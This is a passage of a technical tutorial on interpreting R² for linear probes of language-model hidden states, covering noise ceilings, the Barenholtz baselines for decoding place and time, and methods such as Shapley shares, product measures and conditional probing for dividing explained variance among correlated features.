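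*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports how many principal directions are needed to account for 90% of the variance in each model's middle layer. GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B need only one, while Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 of its 4,096. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A probe of that Qwen layer could therefore reach a weighted R² of 0.9 by predicting one direction perfectly and only the mean for each of the others.

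A trivial feature could explain almost all of the total variance. Suppose one token in 50 is a start token, and that start tokens have a value of 8,000 in one dimension where all other tokens have 0. Suppose also that the other 1,535 dimensions each have variance 1. The large dimension's variance is 8,000² × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 1.25 million, so a single feature that marks start tokens would explain 99.9% of the total.

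The simplest precaution is to drop start tokens before fitting the probe. Standardising the outputs makes the plain and weighted averages equal, but then a nearly constant dimension counts as much as any other. The weighted average is better for questions about the whole hidden state because it does not depend on the choice of axes. It should appear alongside the plain average and the largest dimension's share of the variance, so readers can see whether one dimension dominates.

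Computing R² for a dimension that is constant in the test set involves dividing by zero. scikit-learn scores such a dimension 1 if the predictions are exact and 0 otherwise. In one of its examples, a prediction error of 10⁻⁸ lowers the score from 1 to 0. If there are many such dimensions, rounding error can noticeably change the plain average, but not the variance-weighted average, which gives them zero weight.

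### The ceiling

Brain researchers compare R² with a noise ceiling, which they estimate by presenting the same stimulus several times. A model can explain only the part of the response that repeats. A network without deliberate randomness has no such noise, because it computes the same hidden state for the same input every time, apart from rounding error. An encoding probe with complete features, a flexible enough model and unlimited data would therefore reach an R² of 1. If R² is lower, features are missing, the relationship is not linear, or there are too few samples.

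Two comparisons can partly separate these causes. If R² is higher with all of the training data than with half of it, more data would help. If a nonlinear model does better with the same features, part of the gap comes from the linear map. The rest of the gap most likely depends on something the features leave out.

If a feature depends only on the word, its maximum R² can be computed without fitting a probe. The feature has the same value at every occurrence of a word, so the best possible prediction is that word's mean hidden state. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state is 1 and 3 at two occurrences of "bank", and −3 and −1 at two occurrences of "tree". The total sum of squares is 20. The word means are 2 and −2, which account for 16, so no probe on word-level features, linear or nonlinear, can exceed an R² of 0.8.

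When each word occurs only a few times, the word means vary by chance, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. Suppose the true word means have a variance of 2, the occurrences of a word vary around its mean with a variance of 8, and each word occurs four times. The estimated means then have a variance of 2 + 8/4 = 4. Out of a total variance of 10, this gives a ceiling of 0.4, when the true one is 0.2. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Everyone Was Right* by splitting the occurrences into two halves, computing the word means in each half, and multiplying the two sets of means instead of squaring one. The chance parts of the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero.

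They use the method to study words in grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. Each mean hidden state is the sum of an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for the class, and an interaction specific to the combination. In six pretrained transformers, the interaction was consistently present and grew from layer to layer. An encoding probe with separate columns for words and classes can only add the two parts, so it would need a column for every combination to reach the ceiling for word and class together.

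Hidden states also vary with the next token. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups the hidden states near the end of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models by the next token. Between 79 and 91% of the variance was within groups, except in GPT-2 XL, where it was 69%. Features that depend only on the next token can therefore explain at most 9 to 21% of the variance in those layers, or 31% in GPT-2 XL. Chance variation in the group means inflates these figures by at most two percentage points, because every group had at least 50 occurrences.

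The variance a decoding probe can explain also has a ceiling. If two towns called Springfield lie at latitudes 37 and 42 and the network receives only the name, both have the same hidden state. The probe's best prediction is then 39.5 for both, however accurately the network represents geography.

### Sample size and dimension

The same word-level example shows how much R² depends on the amount of data. Each word has its own column of zeros and ones, and the number of training occurrences grows. OLS predicts each word's training average. By the earlier rule, the best ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the squared true weight. Here the variance of the word means replaces the squared weight, so the best penalty is 8/2 = 4.

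| Training occurrences per word | OLS, training R² | OLS, held-out R² | Ridge (λ = 4), held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The network is the same in every row. Hawinkel and colleagues therefore define held-out R² for a stated training size, and the scores of two probes are comparable only if their training sizes are similar. Five-fold cross-validation estimates the score of a probe trained on 80% of the data, so the probe refitted on all the data usually has a slightly higher R² than the estimate.

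Extra input dimensions can raise R² by adding information or lower it by letting the probe fit noise. When Barenholtz compared Llama-2-7B with 300-dimensional static word vectors, he therefore also reduced the hidden states to 300 principal components, computed from the training rows only. This lowered R² from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death. The number of dimensions thus accounts for very little of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors, which was between 0.28 and 0.41 in R².

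This control would matter more with fewer training places. Barenholtz had about 26,800. If noise makes up 12% of the target's variance and the 300 components keep all the relevant information, the earlier formula for OLS gives an R² of 0.86 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.88 with 300. With 5,000 places, it gives 0.34 and 0.87. A tuned penalty narrows that gap but doesn't close it, so comparing at full dimension could still make the larger representation look worse than it is.

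### An interval for R²

The usual standard error for a cross-validated error is the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by √n. *Cross-validation* (2021) finds that intervals based on it are too narrow on average. Every sample tests one fit and helps to train the others, so the errors are not independent. For R², the denominator, the total variation, is also an estimate. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that the error and the total variation usually rise and fall together, since both come from the same targets, and that a standard error for R² has to include this covariance. Resampling accounts for it if the researcher recomputes both quantities in every resample.

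When samples are related, the resampling should draw whole groups, for the same reason that the split should keep them together. Suppose the test set has 100 speakers with 50 frames each, and the squared errors of two frames from one speaker have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of the mean error is then √(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4 times as large as for independent frames. The researcher therefore draws 100 speakers with replacement, takes all frames of each speaker drawn, and computes R². After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. To compare two probes, the researcher must score both on the same draws, because the same speakers are often hard for both.

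Barenholtz resampled the 273 countries or 29 centuries in his test sets in this way, keeping the fitted probes fixed. His intervals therefore exclude variation from the choice of training sample. Shen and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with ten more random seeds, and the differences in UV between probes had 95% intervals less than 0.002 wide. But all the seeds used the same recordings, so these intervals don't show how much the results would change with new speakers. With only a handful of groups, such as five continents, resampling gives no useful interval, and it is better to list the result for each group.

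An interval is also more informative than a significance test alone. One common test shuffles the predictions many times and compares the real R² with the shuffled scores. In the example with y = x, shuffled predictions have an average R² of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. With a large test set, a probe could pass this test with an R² of −0.1, which is worse than predicting the mean.

### Barenholtz's baselines for place and time

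Barenholtz's study is a good model for comparing a decoding score with the scores of simpler inputs. He took the place names and the names of 37,539 historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, kept their split into training and test sets, and fitted ridge probes to several representations of the same names. For the networks, he chose the layer on part of the training data. These are the held-out R² values:

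| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token before the first layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| No probe: mean of the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

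Averaged word vectors are the same for every place called Springfield. Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a model that gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. For the places and people that have one, entity vectors scored 0.79 on both coordinates and 0.80 on year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 on the same items. Its lead on coordinates is clear (a difference of 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.24), but for year of death the interval includes zero.

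R² doesn't capture all of the difference between these representations. Pythia and the entity vectors have practically the same R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Since R² squares the errors, a few places predicted on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. R² also depends on the spread of the targets. Llama-2's R² for year of death drops from 0.82 to 0.68 for people without an entity vector, whose death years have a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482. With errors of the same size, the narrower spread alone would lower R² to 1 − 0.18 × (482/396)² = 0.73, which is more than half of the drop.

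The last row of the table predicts each place's coordinates as the average of the training places in its true country. It beats every probe, so a network that held only country labels could still get a high R². The value for centuries is 1.00 because death years within a century have a variance of about 100²/12, or 833, while the whole range has a variance of around 200,000.

Barenholtz measured the correlation within countries by subtracting each country's mean from both the predictions and the targets. With Llama-2, it was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude; with GloVe, it was about 0.05. Within centuries, no representation had a correlation above 0.14. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 and 0.94. Most of the network's advantage therefore comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right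 century.

### Removing what word vectors can predict

Barenholtz also tested how much of the probe's success depends on information that the word vectors also contain. He fitted a ridge regression from the static vectors to the hidden states, subtracted its predictions, and trained new probes on the remainder. This removed a third or less of the hidden states' variance. For Llama-2, it lowered R² on the coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the word vectors, and R² on year of death from 0.78 to about 0.3. R² changed almost not at all when he removed as much variance along random directions, or when he used word vectors assigned to the wrong names.

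Both kinds of vector encode the country, which might be all they share. Barenholtz therefore removed everything that a country or century label can predict. This took out a fifth to a quarter of the variance for places and under 4% for people, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. For coordinates, a large drop was nearly inevitable, because hidden states without country differences can only predict differences within countries, which make up 3 to 4% of their variance. Even a network that represented every location perfectly would have had an R² of no more than 0.03 to 0.04.

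The correlation within countries is more informative. New probes trained on the remainder reached 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23. A probe fitted to all places minimises an error that consists mostly of differences between countries, so its results understate how much detail is available within them. Removing the rest of what GloVe shares with the hidden states lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while a random removal of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Word associations therefore contain some of the finer geography, but much of it is not linearly predictable from the GloVe vectors.

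### Holding out continents and periods

Gurnee and Tegmark had already withheld whole countries. Barenholtz withheld each of five continents in turn, and each of five equally large blocks of death years, and pooled the predictions before computing R²:

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
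| Entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

Errors on unseen continents were very large. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees, because the training data contained almost no places that far west. Errors were smaller when the other groups surrounded the held-out one. For Africa, the error was 17 degrees of longitude.

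The negative scores are less bad than they look, because they compare each probe with the mean of all places, including the continent it never saw. Suppose five groups of equal size lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with no variation inside them. Predicting the mean of the four training groups for each held-out group gives squared errors of 6.25, 1.56, 0, 1.56 and 6.25, an average of 3.125 against a total variance of 2. A model without any inputs therefore scores −0.56, and this model is the baseline under Hawinkel and colleagues' definition. If more than half of the variance in death years lies between the five blocks, every representation in the table, including GloVe, beat that baseline on year of death. The representations still differ, since only the two transformers have positive scores for unseen periods.

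Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy, even on new names, cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not conclude that language models lack world models. Each entity vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas a transformer has to work out the place from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. He therefore treats them only as proof that fixed associations can be enough for most of the score. His word averages ignore word order, so they probably understate what associations can do. The largest network he probed has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. The comparison does not include intervention experiments. For future studies, he recommends scoring static vectors on the same items and reporting how much better the network does and whether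 its advantage is more than a finer sorting into groups.

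## Dividing explained variance among correlated features

Much of Llama-2's score in Barenholtz's study came from information that word vectors also contain. In an encoding probe, the input features overlap in the same way. For example, long sentences tend to have deep syntax trees, so sentence length and tree depth are correlated. The joint R² of such features is well defined, but it can be divided among them in more than one reasonable way.

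### Why no single division exists

Suppose that an encoding probe predicts one hidden dimension from two properties of the sentence, its length and the depth of its syntax tree. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden dimension has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.5 with depth, and the two features have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. There are enough samples to ignore estimation error. Using the formulas in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, the OLS weights are

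length: (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.490

depth: (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.157

and the joint R² is 0.490 × 0.6 + 0.157 × 0.5 = 0.3725.

Alone, length explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance and depth explains 0.5² = 0.25. These add up to 0.61, far more than the joint R². If length enters the model first, it gets 0.36 and depth adds only 0.0125. If depth enters first, it gets 0.25 and length adds 0.1225. There is no reason in the data to prefer either order.

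The same problem arises in dividing the variance of the predictions, which is 0.490² + 0.157² + 2 × 0.490 × 0.157 × 0.7, or 0.240 + 0.025 + 0.108. The last term is nonzero only because the two features are correlated, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues set two requirements for a variance decomposition. The features' shares must sum to the model's R², and when the features are uncorrelated, each share must equal the R² of a model fit on that feature alone. Several measures meet both requirements but give different shares when features are correlated.

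### Unique and shared variance

A feature's unique contribution is the drop in R² when the researcher refits the model without it. This is 0.3725 − 0.25 = 0.1225 for length and 0.3725 − 0.36 = 0.0125 for depth. The remaining 0.2375, almost two thirds of the joint R², is shared variance, which either feature could explain alone.

For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the unique contribution of a feature with OLS weight w is

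w²(1 − ρ²)

As ρ approaches 1, both unique contributions go to zero, even if the two features together explain most of the variance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) considers the same behaviour in a closely related measure a fundamental problem. This behaviour is correct if the researcher wants to know what a feature adds to the others on the list. But a small unique contribution does not show that a feature is irrelevant, so researchers should also report the R² for that feature alone.

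Three blocks A, B and C have seven parts: three unique, three shared by exactly two blocks, and one shared by all three. The part that A and B share but C lacks, for example, is

R²(A, C) + R²(B, C) − R²(C) − R²(A, B, C)

Full partitioning with m blocks produces 2^m − 1 parts and requires the same number of fits. The largest example in Dupré la Tour and colleagues' paper has 22 blocks, which would require 4,194,303 fits. They consider full partitioning impractical beyond two or three blocks. Researchers with more blocks can report the m unique contributions, which require only m + 1 fits, and combine the rest into one shared total.

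Another option is to use known relationships between the blocks. In *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024) do this for features from successive layers of a network. Because each layer is a function of the one before, they can limit the analysis to a few targeted comparisons.

### Averaging over orders of entry

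We can split the shared part by averaging each feature's gain in R² over every order in which the features could enter the model. Length adds 0.36 when it enters first and 0.1225 when it enters second, for an average of 0.241. Depth adds 0.25 when it enters first and 0.0125 when it enters second, for an average of 0.131. The two averages sum to the joint R² because the gains in each order sum to it.

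Statisticians call this measure LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that LMG is the Shapley value applied to R². The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With two features, each gets its unique contribution plus half of the shared variance. With more features, each part of the shared variance is divided equally among the features that share it.

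An exact calculation needs the R² of every subset of blocks. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) gives the count as 2^p models for p inputs, including the empty one. Ten blocks therefore require 1,023 fits, since the empty model needs no fitting. For larger numbers of blocks, researchers average over a random sample of orders.

### The product measure

The product measure multiplies each OLS weight by the covariance of its feature with the target. Length gets 0.490 × 0.6 = 0.294 and depth gets 0.157 × 0.5 = 0.078. Each share equals the feature's squared weight plus half of the 0.108 that comes from the correlation between the two features. The measure needs only one fit, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of blocks.

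In a ridge regression, or on held-out data, weight times covariance no longer sums to R². Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore extend the definition. Let ŷᵢ be the part of the prediction that comes from block i, so that the full prediction ŷ is the sum of these parts. If y is centred, the total variation is ||y||², and expanding the squared error gives

R² = 1 − ||y − ŷ||²/||y||² = ŷ·(2y − ŷ)/||y||²

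where the dot stands for the sum of products over samples. Writing the first ŷ as a sum over blocks gives each block the share

ŷᵢ·(2y − ŷ)/||y||²

These shares sum to 1 − error/total whenever the prediction is a sum over blocks, for any penalty and on both training and test data. For OLS on the training data, the residual y − ŷ is orthogonal to every input, so the share reduces to ŷᵢ·y/||y||², which is weight times covariance. (The residual is orthogonal to the prediction, not to the target as Dupré la Tour and colleagues write at one point, but their result holds.) For an encoding probe with many hidden dimensions, the sums run over dimensions as well as samples.

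For example, let y be the sum of two uncorrelated features with variance 1, and suppose that ridge halves both weights from 1 to 0.5. The error variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the variance of y is 2, so R² is 0.75. The extended measure gives each feature 0.5 × 1.5/2 = 0.375, and the two shares sum to 0.75. Weight times covariance would give each feature 0.5/2 = 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

The OLS results for length and depth are:

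| Method | Length | Depth | Unassigned | Fits for m blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and refitting | 0.1225 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 | m + 1 |
| Shapley (LMG) | 0.241 | 0.131 | 0 | 2^m − 1 |
| Product measure | 0.294 | 0.078 | 0 | 1 |

Removing a feature measures the explained variance that the other features cannot replace. The Shapley share is the average gain in R² from adding a feature, with all orders of adding features weighted equally because there is no reason to prefer one. The product measure is the part of a particular fitted model's R² that comes through each feature's weights, so it changes whenever the penalty moves weight from one feature to another.

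*Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the product measure to divide the held-out R² for 114 brain regions among visual features, scene descriptions, and social features such as the number of people on screen. Visual features had the largest and most widespread shares, and no region had a significant share for social features. However, the number of people and the presence of a face correlated strongly with the other two blocks of features in both films, so the model may have used its visual and description weights to predict activity that social features could also have predicted. The result therefore does not rule out that the regions are sensitive to social content.

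### Irrelevant and duplicate features

Now suppose that the hidden dimension depends on length alone. Its correlation with length is still 0.6, but its correlation with depth is only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The OLS weight for depth is zero, and so are depth's unique contribution and product share. Depth's Shapley share is half of 0.42², or 0.088, because depth is correlated with length and so explains some variance when it enters the regression first.

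*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* also criticizes Shapley shares for this. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) defends them as compatible with any causal structure among the inputs, including those where some weights are zero. An input that affects the target only through another input also has a weight of zero, so a zero weight does not prove that an input has no influence.

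An alternative called proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) gives such features almost no credit. In an example from *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026), an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a Shapley share of 0.2028 but a share of only 0.0000005 under an extension of PMVD. However, according to *The Importance of Variable Importance*, PMVD has wide confidence intervals when inputs are correlated, while LMG's are narrow.

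Shapley shares also depend on how the researcher divides the features into blocks. If length appears as two identical blocks in the original example, the two copies split the 0.1225 that was unique to length, and all three blocks split the shared 0.2375. Depth's share drops from 0.131 to 0.0125 + 0.2375/3 = 0.092, although depth itself has not changed. The product measure still gives the copies 0.294 in total if the fit is the minimum-norm solution. With any method, it is best to put different encodings of one property in the same block.

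### Suppression

Shared variance can be negative. Suppose one hidden dimension of a speech network tracks how loudly the speaker talks. The first feature is the loudness of the recording, which includes background noise, and the second is the noise level, measured separately. The hidden dimension correlates at 0.6 with the recording's loudness and at 0 with the noise, and the two features correlate at 0.5 with each other.

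The noise explains nothing alone, but it lets the probe correct the first feature. The OLS weights are 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for loudness and −0.3/0.75 = −0.4 for noise, and the joint R² is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Removing the noise feature lowers R² to 0.36, so its unique contribution is 0.12. The unique contribution of loudness is the full 0.48. The shared variance is therefore

0.36 + 0 − 0.48 = −0.12

Statisticians call this suppression, because the second feature suppresses irrelevant variation in the first. Shared variance can be negative because it is a difference between R² values, not an actual variance. A negative value means that the two features together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. The Shapley shares are 0.42 and 0.06. The product measure gives 0.48 and 0, so it assigns nothing to the second feature, even though removing that feature reduces R² by a quarter. Haufe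 and colleagues' decoder works in the same way when it subtracts the signal from a sensor that records only a disturbance.

A negative product share has a different cause. It occurs when a feature's weight and its correlation with the target have opposite signs. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give an example with perpendicular unit vectors u and v, features x₁ = u − v and x₂ = −u + 2v, and target y = v. The features sum to v, so both weights are 1. Since ||y||² is also 1, the product shares equal the features' dot products with y, which are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The shared variance is still positive. Alone, x₁ explains 0.5 of the variance and x₂ explains 0.8, so their unique contributions are 0.2 and 0.5, and they share 0.3. Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that merging or dropping blocks can sometimes remove negative product shares.

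Suppression also occurs in real data. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* divided an R² of 0.17 among an intelligence test, a visual threshold and gender. Every part that gender shared with another predictor was negative, which the study attributes to suppression.

Some statisticians have argued that such effects can be artefacts of an unstable model. *What makes domain knowledge difficult?* describes this debate and checks its own case by repeating the analysis with cross-validation, uncorrelated principal components, residualised variables and ridge regression, all of which gave consistent results. The same check is sensible for a probe with near-copies among its inputs.

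### Negative values from estimation noise

Adding a block of features to OLS can lower R² on held-out data. It can never lower R² on the training data, because setting the new weights to zero would reproduce the smaller model's fit. Suppose a researcher adds 100 irrelevant columns to length and depth and fits OLS to 1,000 samples. By the earlier formula, the held-out error is 0.6275/(1 − 102/1,000) = 0.699, so R² is 0.301. Without the extra block, R² is 0.371, so the block's measured unique contribution is −0.070.

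The irrelevant block alone has a held-out R² of 1 − 1/(1 − 100/1,000) = −0.111. The variance it shares with the other two features is then 0.371 − 0.111 − 0.301 = −0.041, which looks like suppression. With 100,000 samples, this shared variance and the block's negative unique contribution both shrink to less than 0.001 in size, while real suppression would stay at −0.12. A negative unique contribution therefore indicates the same problems as a negative R².

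If only the joint model overfits, the error is in the opposite direction. A joint R² that is 0.05 too low makes both unique contributions 0.05 too small and the shared variance 0.05 too large. Overfitting can therefore hide suppression or exaggerate redundancy.

Lin and colleagues found that joining large feature blocks in one regression often lowered the held-out R² below that of a single block. They instead fitted a separate ridge regression for each block and averaged the predictions, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In their brain data, this stacked model did at least as well as the best single block, which prevents most negative unique contributions.

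But the constraint on the weights can also distort the division. Suppose two uncorrelated features each explain 0.3 of the variance. Their joint R² is 0.6, but stacking gives each prediction a weight of one half and reaches only 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from the sum of the separate scores gives a shared variance of 0.15, when it should be zero. Stacking also cannot detect suppression, because the suppressor's own model predicts nothing. When there are enough samples, a joint fit with well-chosen penalties is safer.

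### Removing, shuffling and zeroing

Researchers also measure a feature's contribution by shuffling its values across samples or by setting them to zero, its mean after centring. The results depend mainly on whether they fit the model again afterwards. For two standardised features and OLS with plenty of data, the losses in R² are:

| Procedure | Loss in R² | Length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or shuffle, then refit | w²(1 − ρ²) | 0.1225 | 0.0125 |
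| Set to zero in the fitted model | w² | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Shuffle in the fitted model | 2w² | 0.481 | 0.049 |

Without a refit, the weight on depth cannot increase to make up for the missing length feature, so R² falls further. Shuffling lowers R² twice as much as zeroing because it removes the correct values and also adds wrong ones. For length, the drop exceeds the joint R² of 0.3725.

The difference can be very large when inputs are near-copies. In the earlier example with three samples, OLS gave the weights −8 and 10 to two nearly identical inputs and fitted the output exactly. Setting the first input to zero lowers R² from 1 to −14.9. Removing it and refitting lowers R² only to 0.995, because the second input replaces it almost perfectly.

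The refit should include a new search for λ, as in Shen and colleagues' encoding probe, because the best penalty for the full set of features may not be the best for the reduced set.

Shuffling a block and refitting gives the same result as removing it when data are plentiful. The results differ when data are scarce, because shuffling preserves the number of columns. In the example with 100 irrelevant columns, removal raises R² by 0.070. Shuffling the block and refitting leaves R² at about 0.301, so the measured contribution is close to zero, as it should be for a block without information. Researchers can use removal to test whether a probe with this many samples benefits from the block, and shuffling to test whether the block has information beyond what the same number of random columns would provide. They should shuffle whole rows of the block, to keep its columns consistent with one another,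 and average over several shuffles.

Shuffling features within groups tests whether they carry information beyond group membership. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) predicted people's brain activity during video games from the hidden states of language models given descriptions of the same games. They shuffled the hidden states within each game, each level or each episode of play. Even shuffling within an episode, which preserves the episode's average hidden state, substantially reduced accuracy. The predictions therefore relied on more than which game or level the person was playing.

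Zeroing without a refit is suitable when the aim is to exclude a nuisance from the score. Huang and colleagues joined recordings from two films and added a column that was 1 for one film and −1 for the other. During training, the column absorbed the difference in mean signal between the films. They then set the column to zero on the held-out data, so this difference could not contribute to R².

### Regressing out a confound

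Instead of fitting a confound together with the other features, researchers often remove it first. Suppose that sentence length is the feature of interest and tree depth is the confound. Regressing each of the other variables on depth and keeping the residuals gives length − 0.7 × depth, with variance 0.51, and target − 0.5 × depth, with variance 0.75. The covariance of these residuals is 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the cleaned feature explains

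0.25²/0.51 = 0.1225

of the original variance, exactly the unique contribution of length. As a share of the cleaned target's variance it is 0.1225/0.75 = 0.163, so the report should state which denominator it uses. As with scaling, the regression on the confound should use only the training rows.

A common shortcut is to remove depth from the target but not from the length feature. Length then explains only 0.25² = 0.0625, half of its unique contribution, because it still contains variation due to depth that the target no longer has. Huang and colleagues remove head movement from the brain signals but not from the film features. This makes little difference if head movement is nearly unrelated to the film, but it could matter if viewers move more in exciting scenes.

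Regressing out a confound, even when done correctly, gives all of the shared variance to the confound. Depth gets 0.25 and length 0.1225, as if depth had entered the model first. Suppose again that the hidden dimension depends on length alone and that depth correlates with length. Regressing out depth then reduces the variance that length explains from 0.36 to 0.184, which discards about half of a real effect. If a feature still explains variance after the regression, that is good evidence that it matters beyond the confound, but a score near zero is not evidence that the feature has no effect.

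Botos and colleagues include their confounds, such as button presses and time, as extra blocks in the joint model. The regression then estimates all the weights together, but this does not determine how to divide the variance that the blocks share. For that, a researcher has to compare the joint model's score with that of a model containing only the confounds, or use one of the other divisions.

### Conditional probing

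The same problem arises in decoding, where the researcher wants to know what the hidden states add to a simpler input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual comparison, which subtracts the score of a baseline, such as word vectors, from the score of the hidden states. Suppose that the baseline explains 0.36 of a property's variance, the hidden states explain 0.25, and both together explain 0.3725. The hidden states add 0.0125 to what the baseline explains, but the usual comparison gives −0.11, which suggests that they are worse than the baseline.

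Conditional probing measures what the hidden states add to a baseline. It trains one probe on the baseline and the hidden states together, and another on the baseline and a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores is the unique contribution of the hidden states. Because both probes are trained, this is not the same as setting part of a fitted model to zero. The hidden states are inputs here, whereas an encoding probe predicts them.

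Hewitt and colleagues use linear classifiers and measure how many bits of usable information they gain about the property. "Usable" means available to this type of probe, since a more flexible one might extract more. They tested ELMo, a language model with two layers that take context into account, and used its context-free word vectors as the baseline:

| Property | Usual, layer 1 | Usual, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
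|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 classes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer holds 0.04 bits less information about part of speech than the first under the usual comparison, but only 0.02 bits less under conditional probing, so part of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already provide. In the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, the usual comparison shows part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already in the word vectors fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend across RoBERTa's layers for sentiment or for names of people and places.

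In principle, the conditional score cannot be lower than the usual one, because a probe that also receives the baseline could ignore it. For the first sentiment score in the table, it is 0.01 bits lower, which gives a rough idea of the estimation error.

### Sparse features and brain activity

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, applied several of these methods to the same data. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, on the layers of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 sorted the features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other features, and two annotators checked a sample. Ridge regressions on these features then predicted the brain activity of eight people as they listened to 27 stories, with whole stories held out. At layer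 24, the joint R² was 0.092:

| Feature type | R² alone | Unique contribution | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Prediction-related | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.083 |

Subtracting the unique contributions from the joint R² leaves 0.026 of shared variance, or 28% of the joint R². The paper's methods section gives about 22%, which does not match these figures. Guo and colleagues suggest that the shared part reflects interactions between meaning and syntax, but shared variance measures overlap, and a linear model without product terms contains no interactions. The shared parts that involve the syntactic features total only 0.005, which is the difference between what those features explain alone and what they contribute uniquely.

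The 0.026 also seems to be a net figure. Without the semantic features, the other four types together should explain 0.092 − 0.048 = 0.044, but their separate R² values add up to only 0.027. Some of the shared parts must therefore be negative. This could be suppression, or it could result from how the scores were averaged. The values in the first column match the squares of the average correlations over voxels, and squares of averages need not add up like the R² values of a single voxel.

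The Shapley shares should sum to the joint R² of 0.092, but they sum to 0.083. Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders instead of using every subset, but this cannot explain the gap, because the gains in each order sum to the joint R². They report the semantic share as 65%, which is a percentage of 0.083. As a percentage of the joint R², it is 59%, not much higher than the unique semantic share of 52%.

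They also set the semantic features to their mean values without refitting and report a drop of 0.14, more than the joint R². A squared correlation cannot fall by more than its starting value, but 1 − error/total can, because it can become negative. When they fitted new regressions without the semantic features, the correlation fell from 0.304 to between 0.189 and 0.194, a drop of about 0.055 in its square. A smaller drop after refitting is expected when the remaining features can partly replace the missing ones.

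Despite these inconsistencies, semantic features rank first by a wide margin on every measure. They are also the largest group, making up 41% of all features at this layer. To control for size, Guo and colleagues drew the same number of features at random. These reached a correlation of 0.198, compared with 0.285 for the semantic features, so the group's size can account for much of its score but not all of it.

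## How the penalty changes each feature's apparent contribution

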